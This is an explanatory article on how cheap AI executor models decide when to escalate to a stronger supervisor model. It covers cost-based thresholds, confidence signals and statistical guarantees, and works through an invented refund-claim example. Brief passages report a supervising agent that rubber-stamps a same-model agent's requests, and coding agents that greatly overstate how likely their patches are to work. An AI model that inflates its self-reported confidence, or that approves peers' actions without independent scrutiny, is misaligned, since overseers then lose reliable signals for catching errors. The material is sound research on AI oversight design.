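# Escalation thresholds when one capable model supervises many cheap executors

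## How one supervisor and many executors divide the work

Many automated systems split their work between cheap workers, which handle routine cases, and a stronger, costlier supervisor, which handles the cases the workers escalate. For example, Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a driverless taxi that reaches a construction site with traffic cones in an unusual pattern. The car's software may be able to work out which lane is closed, but it can also send the question to a remote human, who sees live camera feeds and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The human can mark a lane as closed, name a lane to use or propose a path. The car continues to drive itself while it waits, and Waymo reports that the software resolves the vast majority of such situations without help. Waymo still had to decide how unsure the software must be before it sends a question.

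An *executor* is a cheap automated worker that handles routine cases: a small language model, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) or a robot. The *supervisor* is a more capable and more expensive model or, in robot fleets, a human. *Escalation* is when an executor passes a decision or control to the supervisor, and the *escalation rate* is the share of decisions that executors escalate. A *kept decision* is one that an executor makes without escalating.

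In *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), the executor makes a prediction, estimates the chance that it is right, and escalates if the estimate falls below a cut-off called the *escalation threshold*. With a threshold of 90%, an executor that puts its chances at 93% acts, and one that puts them at 85% escalates. Executors make this choice with every tool call, reply or committed change, so a system has a threshold even if nobody set one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight language models how accurate a given prediction was likely to be, without mentioning costs, and recorded when the models escalated to a human. GPT-5-mini escalated more often than not only when the stated accuracy was below about 53%. For GPT-5-nano, from the same family, the figure was 91%.

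An executor's *policy* is whatever determines its behaviour: weights (the learned numbers inside a model), prompt, rules, code or stored instructions. A *rewrite* is a change the supervisor makes to the executors' policy. Unlike an escalation, which settles one case, a rewrite changes how executors treat every later case.

### Three practices the subject draws on

Classifier cascades are the oldest of the three. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, built a face detector that had to inspect a huge number of small windows in each image, almost none of which contained a face. Their first stage checks two simple features in about 60 processor instructions. They tuned it to pass nearly every face, along with about 40% of the windows without one. Windows that pass go on to later stages that need more computation, with 38 stages in all,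 and a window that fails at any stage is permanently rejected. An earlier detector by Rowley and colleagues had also used a fast network to screen candidates for a slow one. When escalating cases, a fast first stage can likewise be quite inaccurate overall, as long as it seldom makes the one error that no later stage can undo. The comparison fails because an early stage in the cascade can reject a window but never accept one, while an executor that settles refund claims can wrongly grant a claim or wrongly refuse it.

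Companies that serve large language models face the same calculation, with workers that can do a far wider range of tasks. Moslem and Kelleher's survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), distinguishes two techniques. A *router* reads the query and picks a model before any model has attempted an answer. In a *cascade*, a small model answers first and a larger one takes over only if the answer looks inadequate. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) adds the option of handing over partway through the attempt. This literature supplies many methods for guessing whether a cheap model will succeed. It also shows that a good router over several models can beat the strongest of them working alone, so the strongest model must sometimes be wrong where a weaker one is right. These findings only partly apply to a fleet of executors. Moslem and Kelleher treat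 the router as separate from the models it chooses among, whereas an executor often has to judge its own work. A query is also easier to hand over than the situation of a robot stuck across a pavement or a software agent that has already sent half of a batch of emails, because the supervisor then has to take account of what has already happened.

Robot fleets rely on human helpers, whose time is limited. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports on more than 20 delivery robots in Seoul that cover over 7,000 kilometres a month. Despite the headline, the 99.2% is a share of distance, not of journeys. At that rate, humans step in for about 56 kilometres a month, but the figure doesn't show how many deliveries that distance involves. Anyone comparing escalation rates therefore has to check what each rate counts.

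*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the robot case in general form. N robots run the same policy in separate environments, supervised by M humans, with M much smaller than N. Each human can help only one robot at a time, and an allocation rule decides at every moment who helps whom. The humans' corrections become training data for the policy that all the robots share. Robotics therefore contributes the queue, the transfer of control and the policy that changes while in use. It is a weaker guide to supervision by a model because its supervisors are people, whose limits differ from a model's.

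### What changes when the supervisor is a model

Human supervisors are slow and scarce. Hoque and colleagues note that people tire and cannot attend to many robots at once. An operator can double the capacity of a model supervisor by starting a second copy and paying for the computing, whereas doubling remote staff requires hiring and training people. However, the second copy does not provide an independent opinion.

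By a standard formula, k equally accurate judges whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine model judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the test items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. As k grows, the formula levels off at 1/ρ, so even at this lower correlation, no number of extra judges would provide as much information as five independent ones. Both panels consisted of different models. The errors of copies of a single supervisor have a correlation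 close to 1, so even a thousand copies provide about as much information as one.

For escalation, errors shared by the executor and supervisor matter more than errors shared by copies of the executor, because a review helps only where the supervisor gets right what the executor gets wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models on one leaderboard both missed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

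There is little evidence that taking the supervisor from a different model family than the executors prevents many shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims and read each verdict from the model's internal activity. Pairing models across families cut the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly. Joint error depends on how often each model is wrong as well as on how far their errors coincide, so a more accurate supervisor may help more than one from a different family.

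Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by one AI agent, with a second agent supervising it as chief executive. When the shopkeeper asked to treat customers leniently, the chief executive refused more than a hundred requests and approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds, which give up the full price of a sale, tripled, and store credits doubled. Anthropic observed that the supervisor shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots, as one would expect of two agents built on the same model. The company had also changed the shopkeeper's model, tools and instructions, so the supervisor's effect on profits can't be isolated. The case does show that an approval step may filter out little when the approver has the same inclinations as the applicant.

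### Assigning, advising and sharing a pool

Systems also differ in who starts the exchange, which determines where the threshold sits. In one common design, a large supervisor model breaks a task into parts and assigns each part to a smaller model. The supervisor therefore judges what the smaller models can manage before they attempt the work. An executor that runs into trouble needs a separate way to report back. If the designer hasn't provided one, the supervisor's initial estimate is the only threshold.

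Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reverses this design. A cheaper model runs the whole task, calling tools and reading results, and consults a stronger model when it meets a decision it cannot reasonably solve. The adviser reads the shared context and returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. It never uses tools or writes to the user. The weaker model therefore judges when to escalate. Developers can cap the number of consultations, but a cap doesn't help if the executor consults the adviser too rarely. The executor can also make mistakes when it applies the advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a similar division of work, in which the car's software may use or reject a remote human's suggestions.

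When many executors share a pool of helpers, they compete for help. Hoque and colleagues give each robot a priority score and send the next free human to the highest-scoring robot that has no help yet. Whether a robot gets help therefore depends on what the other robots are doing at that moment. A threshold that suits one executor working alone may produce more requests than the pool can handle when a thousand executors use it. Real systems mix these designs. Waymo's cars, for example, consult advisers and also share them, with about 70 on duty for 3,000 cars.

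### An invented fleet, and how it can go wrong

This example is invented, with round numbers to make the arithmetic easy. A retailer uses 1,000 executors to settle refund claims. Any executor can escalate a claim to the one supervisor, a larger model whose decision is final.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Executors | 1,000 |
| Decisions per executor | 60 an hour |
| Cost of a wrong decision | $20 |
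| Cost of a supervisor review | $0.40 |
| Time a review takes | 20 seconds |
| Share of reviews the supervisor gets right | 97% |
| Reviews that can run at once | 5 |

The fleet makes 60,000 decisions an hour. Two of the figures are simplified. Every mistake costs $20, whether the retailer refused money it owed or paid money it did not owe, and the supervisor is right 97% of the time on easy and hard claims alike. Shaikh's mathematical model also assumes that its stronger agent's accuracy does not vary with difficulty. Because models tend to share errors, a real supervisor would probably do worse than its average on the claims that executors find difficult.

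If the executors get 4% of claims wrong and escalate nothing, they make 2,400 wrong decisions an hour, at a cost of $48,000. About 2,330 of these are *missed escalations*, meaning wrong decisions that the executors kept but the supervisor would have corrected. No threshold could have prevented the other 70 or so, because the supervisor would have got them wrong too.

If the executors escalate everything, the reviews cost $24,000 an hour and the supervisor's 3% error rate costs another $36,000, so the retailer pays $12,000 an hour more than it did with no supervisor. The supervisor also could not keep up, because 60,000 reviews of 20 seconds each take about 333 hours for every hour of claims, and it can supply only five.

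Excessive escalation is easy to notice because it raises the bill and lengthens the queue. Missed escalations are harder to notice because the supervisor never receives those claims, and the retailer learns of them only by checking the decisions executors kept or hearing from angry customers. Lowering the number of escalations can therefore look like progress while unnoticed errors accumulate. Shaikh identifies the confidently wrong executor as the failure that limits the whole method. If an executor reports a 99% chance of being right on a claim it has misjudged, that claim won't be escalated at any practical threshold.

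A supervisor that also rewrites the executors' policy can spread one mistake to all of them. Suppose it reviews a run of claims about late parcels and adds a rule on them to the prompt that all 1,000 executors share. A mistake in one review costs $20, but a faulty rule that causes errors on one claim in ten produces 6,000 wrong decisions and a loss of $120,000 in the first hour. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which many executors fail together because they share the same fault. The executors may also remain as confident as before, in which case the escalation rate stays flat while the losses grow.

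## Setting the threshold from the costs of error and of help

An executor with a provisional answer can act on it or escalate. Let p be its chance of being right, q the supervisor's chance of being right on the same case, L the cost of an error and g the cost of escalating, including any cost of waiting. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. Escalating costs g for certain, and the supervisor may still be wrong, so its expected cost is g + (1 − q)L. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

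g + (1 − q)L < (1 − p)L,

which rearranges to

p < q − g/L.

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold, in the form Shaikh derives. For the refund fleet it is 0.97 − 0.40/20 = 0.95. Escalating a claim costs an average of $1.00, with 40 cents for the review and 60 cents for the supervisor's errors. Acting without escalating costs an average of $2.00 if the executor is 90% likely to be right and $0.80 if it is 96% likely.

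The executors are right on 96% of claims, just above the threshold, so sending every claim to the supervisor lost money. Escalation saves money only if executors can tell hard claims from easy ones. Suppose that a tenth of claims are hard and executors get 78% of those right and 98% of the rest. Their overall accuracy is still 96%, but escalating only the 6,000 hard claims would cut the hourly cost from $48,000 to $27,600.

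With a perfect supervisor, q is 1 and the threshold becomes 1 − g/L. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use this version, in which an error four times as costly as an escalation gives a threshold of 75%. It comes from a rule in Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) for pattern recognisers that may decline to answer. In Chow's model, as described in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021), declining has a fixed cost, and the recogniser should decline whenever the expected cost of its best answer is higher. The executor can follow such a rule without an exact value of p. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, it makes no difference whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96 (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020).

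An error in the estimate matters when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the executor's confidence always raises the expected cost. If the threshold is 95% and an executor overstates its chance of success by three points, it escalates only when its true chance is below 92%. Mistakes about L often matter less. If errors in the fleet cost $40 instead of $20, the threshold moves only from 0.95 to 0.96, whereas a five-point mistake about q moves it by five points.

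### The supervisor's success on the case in hand

Using the supervisor's average accuracy for q assumes that claims that are hard for executors are no harder than usual for the supervisor. An executor might have a 60% chance of being right about a claim that depends on a blurred photograph. With q at 97%, escalating that claim appears to save $7.00. But if the supervisor can't read the photograph either and also has a 60% chance of being right, the retailer pays 40 cents without improving its chance of a correct answer. In Shaikh's code experiment, the stronger model solved 81% of all tasks but only 56% of those the weaker one had failed.

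*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best rule for a cascade of two classifiers is to escalate a case when q − p for that case exceeds the cost of escalating divided by the cost of an error. In the fleet, this means escalating a claim when the supervisor is more than two percentage points more likely than the executor to be right about it.

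They also found that the executor's confidence is enough by itself to choose which cases to escalate first if ranking cases by p gives the same order as ranking them by p − q. This holds when the supervisor is equally accurate on every case, or when its accuracy falls on harder cases but more slowly than the executor's. The operator still needs to know q to decide where to stop escalating.

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three situations that break the condition, all with image classifiers. In one, the second model was a dog specialist, trained on every dog picture in the collection but few others. A rule based on the first model's confidence sent the specialist many pictures of other things, which it classified badly. A rule that compared both models' confidence did much better, but it had to run the second model on every picture, which a cascade is meant to avoid. The researchers then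 trained a small network to predict the gap between the two models from the first model's output alone. This recovered accuracy, especially when few cases could be escalated. In another experiment, on a different dataset, they gave random labels to the training examples from some classes, and the network learned not to escalate pictures that neither model could classify. The network also helped when some classes were rare in training but common in testing, because the larger model was more accurate on those classes.

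In one version of the dog experiment, the learned rule fitted its training data closely but failed on new pictures. It also can do no better than ordinary confidence if nothing in the executor's output predicts where the supervisor will fail.

The retailer could measure q directly by sending the supervisor a sample of claims from each level of executor confidence and checking the results. Suppose the supervisor gets 90% right on claims where the executors get 78%, but only 61% where they get 60%. Escalating saves $2.00 a claim in the first group and loses 20 cents a claim in the second. The executors should then escalate moderately doubtful claims but not the most doubtful ones, a rule that no single threshold on p can implement.

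### Stopping instead of acting or escalating

For those most doubtful claims, the executor may do best to stop, for example by holding the refund until an employee can look at it. If stopping costs s, it is the best choice when s is smaller than both (1 − p)L and g + (1 − q)L. This means p must be below 1 − s/L and q below 1 − (s − g)/L.

Suppose that stopping, which here means holding the claim, costs the retailer $3 in staff time and annoyed customers. On an ordinary claim, escalation costs $1.00, so stopping is never the cheapest option. On the blurred photograph, where both models have a 60% chance of being right, acting costs $8.00, escalating $8.40 and stopping $3.00. Stopping is the cheapest option whenever p is below 85% and q is below 87%. The cost of stopping, s, depends heavily on the setting. A robot that stops halfway across a road may cause more harm than one that takes a doubtful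 step.

The supervisor should also be able to stop, because an executor often can't tell that a claim is too hard for the supervisor. If the supervisor recognises this and holds the claim, the escalation costs $3.40 instead of $8.40, so a poor estimate of q costs much less.

### Budgets for escalation

Franc and colleagues note that the costs of errors and of help sometimes come in different physical units, as when one is a missed diagnosis and the other is a doctor's time, so they can't be compared directly. An operator can instead limit the share of cases that executors may escalate and minimise errors within that limit, or cap the error rate among the decisions executors keep and escalate as little as possible. Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as assigning comparable costs to errors and help: the executor acts if its expected loss is below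 a cut-off and escalates if it is above, with a random choice for some cases exactly at the cut-off. Their proof concerns a classifier that declines to answer, but Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a limit on the share of cases escalated also corresponds to a cost per escalation when a fallible second model takes over.

An operator can use that correspondence to check whether a budget is sensible. The refund supervisor can finish 900 reviews an hour, or 1.5% of the fleet's decisions. If it uses them all on hard claims and gets 97% of those right, each review prevents $3.80 of expected losses. The budget makes sense only if a review costs about $3.80. A review actually costs 40 cents, so the retailer should buy more review capacity. A budget also doesn't change with the difficulty of the day's claims. If a faulty product doubles the number of hard claims, executors still escalate 900 an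 hour and decide the rest themselves.

An operator can also set the threshold by deciding how much accuracy to give up relative to the supervisor. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) describes cascades for scoring educational assessments. The researchers tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 and chose the cheapest that kept kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, within 0.02 of the large model's. With Claude models, this cut costs by 76% and median response time by 61%. With Gemini models, the cascade still fell 0.026 short because the small model's confidence was a poor predictor of its errors. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same data they used to evaluate them, so an operator would need a separate labelled set.

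### Error caps with a statistical guarantee

A threshold may meet an error cap on a small sample by luck. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) guards against this with a standard upper bound on the true error rate, given the number of errors in the sample. For a threshold fixed in advance, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of kept decisions are wrong takes about 300 checked decisions with no errors. Trying several thresholds on the same sample requires more checked decisions.

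Shen used 200 labelled questions for each of two tests and eleven small models, which made 22 combinations. With the error rate capped at 20%, only three combinations had a threshold that passed, and with a cap of 10% none did. The best combination had an error rate of 8.1% on the remaining questions, but 200 examples were too few to establish that it was below 10%, so a threshold can fail even when the model is accurate enough. Shen recommends that a system without a certified threshold refuse to act alone.

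Many other guarantees rely on *conformal prediction*, which produces a set of plausible answers. The operator collects labelled cases and records the probability the model gave to the correct answer in each. For a target of 85%, the operator chooses a cut-off that about 85% of these probabilities reach, with a small correction for sample size. On a new case, the model keeps every answer whose probability reaches the cut-off. If the new case comes from the same source as the labelled ones, the probability of its correct answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in their ranking, so the set contains that answer at least 85% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will leave more answers in the set.

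*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies this method, under the name KnowNo, to robots that plan with a language model. The model proposes several next steps, and the robot acts if only one survives the cut-off. Otherwise it asks a human, who picks one or halts the robot if none is right. A robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, with a metal and a plastic bowl on the counter, would ask which one. In a food-sorting task with a target of 75%, the robot succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of steps, whereas a simpler rule tuned to the same planning success asked at 72%. However, it needed help at least once in 92% of trials. The guarantee limits errors but not how often the robot needs help. In a kitchen task, replacing the language model with a weaker one raised the share of cases needing help from 67% to 86%,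 while planning success stayed on target.

Researchers have since extended such guarantees to cascades of language models. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) applies them to models that judge other models' output, guaranteeing a level of agreement with humans. Dou, Lian and Li (2026), in *Conformal Cascade*, let a model answer only if its set of possible answers has shrunk to one. Errors can add up across the models, so a two-model cascade with a 10% error limit at each stage guarantees only a 20% limit overall, unless a further assumption holds, which they could not verify. In their tests with Llama models and a 10% limit, the set missed the correct answer on fewer than 10% of questions in six of eight benchmarks, and on 12.4% and 13.0% in the other two. On two of the hardest benchmarks, the small model's set never shrank to one answer, so the cascade escalated every question.

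These caps are comparable only if their error rates use the same denominator. In *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that keeps 10 of 100 questions and gets two of those 10 wrong. Its errors are 20% of kept decisions but 2% of all questions. Shen caps the first figure, while Sun and colleagues cap the second, which lets them divide one error allowance among the stages of a cascade. A 2% cap on all questions can therefore allow an executor to get 20% of its kept decisions wrong. Their main comparison used a cap of 45%, far looser than most operators would accept.

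Conformal guarantees assume that the labelled cases and later cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. New products, new kinds of fraud or a rewrite of the executors' policy can each break this assumption. Shen's certificate needs a similar assumption. When he applied thresholds set on school science questions to questions designed to exploit common misconceptions, all five models he tested exceeded the 20% cap, by between 1.3 and 30.6 percentage points.

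An executor's own actions can also break the assumption, because a robot's first move changes what it sees next. Ren and colleagues deal with this by calibrating on whole sequences of steps and scoring each sequence by its weakest step. Their guarantee still requires the human to give correct help and the robot to succeed at the chosen step.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average, and Dou and colleagues warn that it does not protect subgroups. If 5% of refund claims were written in a foreign language, and executors got 20% of those wrong but only 1% of the rest, their overall error rate would still be just under 2%.

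### When some errors cost far more than others

The fleet's threshold of 0.95 assumes that every error costs $20. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost that varies by case, so the threshold varies too. An escalation threshold can vary in the same way if L is the cost of an error on the particular claim being checked. If the error can be undone, L is the cost of finding and reversing it plus any harm done in the meantime; otherwise, L is the full loss.

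The other figures in the table are the same as before. The supervisor is right 97% of the time, a review costs $0.40, and stopping costs $3.

| Cost of an error | Escalate rather than act if p is below | Stop rather than act if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 77% | never |
| $20 | 95% | 85% |
| $200 | 96.8% | 98.5% |
| $2,000 | 96.98% | 99.85% |

A single threshold of 95% makes the executor escalate some claims when acting would cost less, and act on others when escalating or stopping would cost less. On a $2 claim where the executor is 90% likely to be right, it escalates at an expected cost of 46 cents, although acting would cost 20 cents. On a $200 claim where it is 96% likely to be right, it acts at an expected cost of $8, although escalating would cost $6.40 and stopping only $3.

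As errors become more expensive, the escalation threshold rises towards q but never passes it. If an error on a claim costs $2,000, an executor that is 98% likely to be right would therefore act rather than escalate to a supervisor that is right 97% of the time. Acting has an expected cost of $40 and escalating $60.40, but stopping costs $3. With this supervisor, stopping beats escalating once an error costs more than about $87. For actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a customer's records, a higher escalation threshold is therefore a poor substitute for the option to stop. An ordinary error cap doesn't help either, because it treats a $2,000 mistake the same as a $2 one. The operator would have to weight errors by cost or set a separate cap for expensive decisions, which would need enough labelled examples of those decisions to support it.

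The retailer could also require the executor and supervisor to agree before an irreversible action, and stop if they don't. This works well only if they make different mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. If the two models' errors on the $2,000 claim were independent, both would be wrong 0.06% of the time, at an expected cost of $1.20. If the supervisor repeated half of the executor's mistakes, both would be wrong 1% of the time, at an expected cost of $20, and stopping for $3 would again be cheaper.

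## Choosing a signal of doubt and checking it

The threshold rule compares p, the executor's chance of being right, with a number calculated from costs. The operator can't observe p directly and has to estimate it from a signal, such as the probabilities of the words in the answer, a confidence percentage the executor outputs, or the agreement between several attempts.

A signal can rank answers badly, scoring wrong ones as high as right ones. Researchers usually measure ranking with the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A signal can also rank well but be poorly *calibrated*, meaning that its confidence doesn't match the actual success rate. For example, answers scored at 95% may be right only 80% of the time. Researchers measure this mismatch with the *expected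 calibration error*. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

Good calibration alone is not enough. The refund executors are right on 96% of claims, so they would be perfectly calibrated if they reported 96% confidence on every claim, but at a threshold of 95% they would never escalate. An operator can correct a signal's scale with a set of checked cases, but this doesn't improve how well the signal ranks claims by their likelihood of error. It therefore makes sense to choose a signal for its ranking and correct its scale afterwards.

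### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each a probability. *Token confidence* averages these probabilities over the answer. In the version that *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) sets out, an answer whose m tokens had probabilities ℓ₁ to ℓₘ scores

exp((ln ℓ₁ + … + ln ℓₘ)/m),

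which is their geometric mean. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 score 0.6. The calculation is almost free once the answer exists, although some commercial services don't release the probabilities. Its weakness is that it measures how predictable the wording is. In a long answer, one doubtful figure can disappear among dozens of routine words.

The operator can also ask the model how sure it is. Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters whether they could answer a question correctly, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. The paper compares this score with token confidence and with a predictor trained on 1,000 labelled exam questions to estimate, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. The table gives averages over the three models on exam questions like those used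 in training and on trivia questions, which the predictor was not trained on.

| Signal | AUROC, exam questions | AUROC, trivia | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.68 | 0.78 | 1.5–4.8 seconds |
| Yes-or-no self-assessment | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.5–0.8 seconds |
| Trained predictor | 0.66 | 0.55 | under 0.001 seconds |

Token confidence takes the longest to obtain because the model must write its answer first. Even so, an AUROC of 0.68 means that when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the wrong one gets the higher confidence score about a third of the time.

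Some models state their confidence much more accurately than others. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and guessing at random among four options while reporting 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five models scored worse than that, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103. Within each generation the larger model did better, which is a problem for anyone choosing a cheap executor. Small models may hardly vary their stated confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether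 they are right or wrong. Training can make this worse. In *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026), a fine-tuned model learned to write 0.95 in its confidence field by default.

Long tasks are a harder test. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 software tasks, then asked a second agent, built on the same model, how likely each finished patch was to work. The average estimate was 73% with GPT-5.2-Codex and 77% with Gemini 3 Pro, but the success rates were 35% and 22%. The estimates also ranked the patches poorly, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 but more than doubled the cost of a review. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates reduced the error to 0.01 with no extra model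 calls. Neither method ranked GPT's patches any better, so an operator would know that about a third of them worked, but not which ones.

### Agreement between attempts and between models

If an executor answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, disagreement among the answers suggests that it is guessing. The simplest score is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. *Semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning and computes

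H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. H is zero when all the answers agree and highest when they are all different.

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested this with a small Gemma model, a larger one as supervisor and 250 school mathematics problems. With ten attempts per problem, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.87 for detecting the small model's errors, compared with 0.65 for token confidence. The drawback is that the executor makes all ten attempts on every problem, including the ones it keeps. If one supervisor call costs as much as γ executor attempts, k attempts and an escalation rate of r cost k + rγ per problem, whereas sending everything to the supervisor costs γ. Sampling is cheaper only if

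γ > k/(1 − r).

The larger Gemma model used about 12 times as much compute as the small one, judging by parameter counts. Counting one attempt by the small model as one unit, the system used 16.7 units per problem with ten attempts and 56% of problems escalated, while the larger model alone would have used 12. Five attempts ranked the problems as well as ten, and combining them with token confidence reduced the total to 9.8 units, with slightly higher accuracy than the larger model alone. For the refund fleet, if one attempt costs a cent, nine extra attempts on every claim would cost $5,400 an hour, more than twice the $2,400 it costs to review all 6,000 hard claims.

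A signal can also get a high AUROC by tracking something much easier to compute. On a set of artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy scored 0.83 and 0.87 in two runs. Pishehvar and colleagues ranked the same problems by the number of digits and operations in the question, which a one-line text search can count, and got 0.84 and 0.83. On the school problems, however, semantic entropy clearly beat a measure of difficulty taken from the worked solutions. The retailer could make the same check by ranking claims by value or number of items before paying for anything more elaborate. It should also distrust small trials. Token confidence had an AUROC of 0.86 in a pilot with 15 arithmetic problems, but 0.43, worse than guessing, with 96 problems.

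Repeated attempts can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected wrong answers that a model repeated in all of 15 further attempts. Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between attempts. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. Repeated errors will therefore make up a growing share of errors as executors improve.

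A different model may not repeat the mistake. When Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found among models' wrong answers, because their figure covers only questions that both models got wrong.

Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, had several small models answer each question and escalated when their answers differed in meaning. With 40% of the large model's computing budget, this method scored 84.3% on questions about a supplied text, compared with 82.3% for escalation based on token confidence. On trivia questions without a supplied text, it scored 75.0%, compared with 77.6% for token confidence.

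It takes less computation to have a second model read the answer without writing its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how improbable each token of the first model's answer was according to the second model. On exam questions, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. It helped less with mathematics, and on some trivia tests the first model's token confidence did better. The second model doesn't have to be stronger than the first, so one executor could check another.

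### Trained predictors and outside checks

All these signals indicate whether the executor is wrong, but the decision to escalate depends on whether the supervisor would do better. Semantic entropy's AUROC in the school mathematics test fell from 0.87 to 0.73 when Pishehvar and colleagues used it to pick out the problems that the small model got wrong and the larger one got right. An operator who has run both models on a set of past cases can train a predictor to identify such cases directly.

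Some predictors use only the text of the case. Others, called *probes*, use the executor's internal activity, often before it starts writing. A probe in Pishehvar and colleagues' companion project raised the AUROC for useful escalations from 0.73 to 0.90, but they chose it after trying many variants and tested it on only 26 problems. According to *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes that run before an answer begins become less accurate when the model reasons at length. For coding agents, *Agent psychometrics* (2026) estimates the agent's ability and the task's difficulty separately, which allows predictions for new pairings of agent and task.

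A trained predictor adds very little computation to each decision, but it needs labelled cases and may learn only which topics are easy in its training data. Nguyen's predictor fell almost to chance on trivia for this reason, while token confidence, which needs no training, improved. The predictor was a simplified version of a published router, and a richer one might transfer better.

Outside checks don't depend on any model's opinion. A coding agent can run a test suite, and a refund executor's decision can go through fixed rules: the order exists, the refund is no larger than the price paid, and the courier's record matches the customer's account. These checks take little compute to run, but someone has to write and maintain them, and they catch only the mistakes that the people who wrote them foresaw. Suppose the retailer's rules flag 30% of wrong decisions and 0.5% of right ones. Of the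 fleet's 60,000 decisions an hour, they would flag 720 wrong and 288 right ones, so a flagged decision has only a 29% chance of being right. A decision that passes has a 97% chance, barely above the 96% before the check. A failed check should therefore trigger escalation however confident the executor is, and decisions that pass still need the other signals.

Averaging several signals can work worse than using one alone. On one of Nguyen's models, token confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.71, while the average of all the signals had an AUROC of 0.52. The retailer would do better to fit the weights on labelled claims and check the result on claims it had set aside.

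### When the model itself decides to escalate

Many executors have no numerical score, only an instruction to ask for help when unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds that models apply in that situation. They built four tasks from records of human decisions: whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. They used a fifth task, on moral dilemmas, as a side check. They gave each of eight models a hint about its likely accuracy, such as that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. They then fitted a line to each model's escalation rate at different stated accuracies and took the point where it crossed 50% as the model's implicit threshold.

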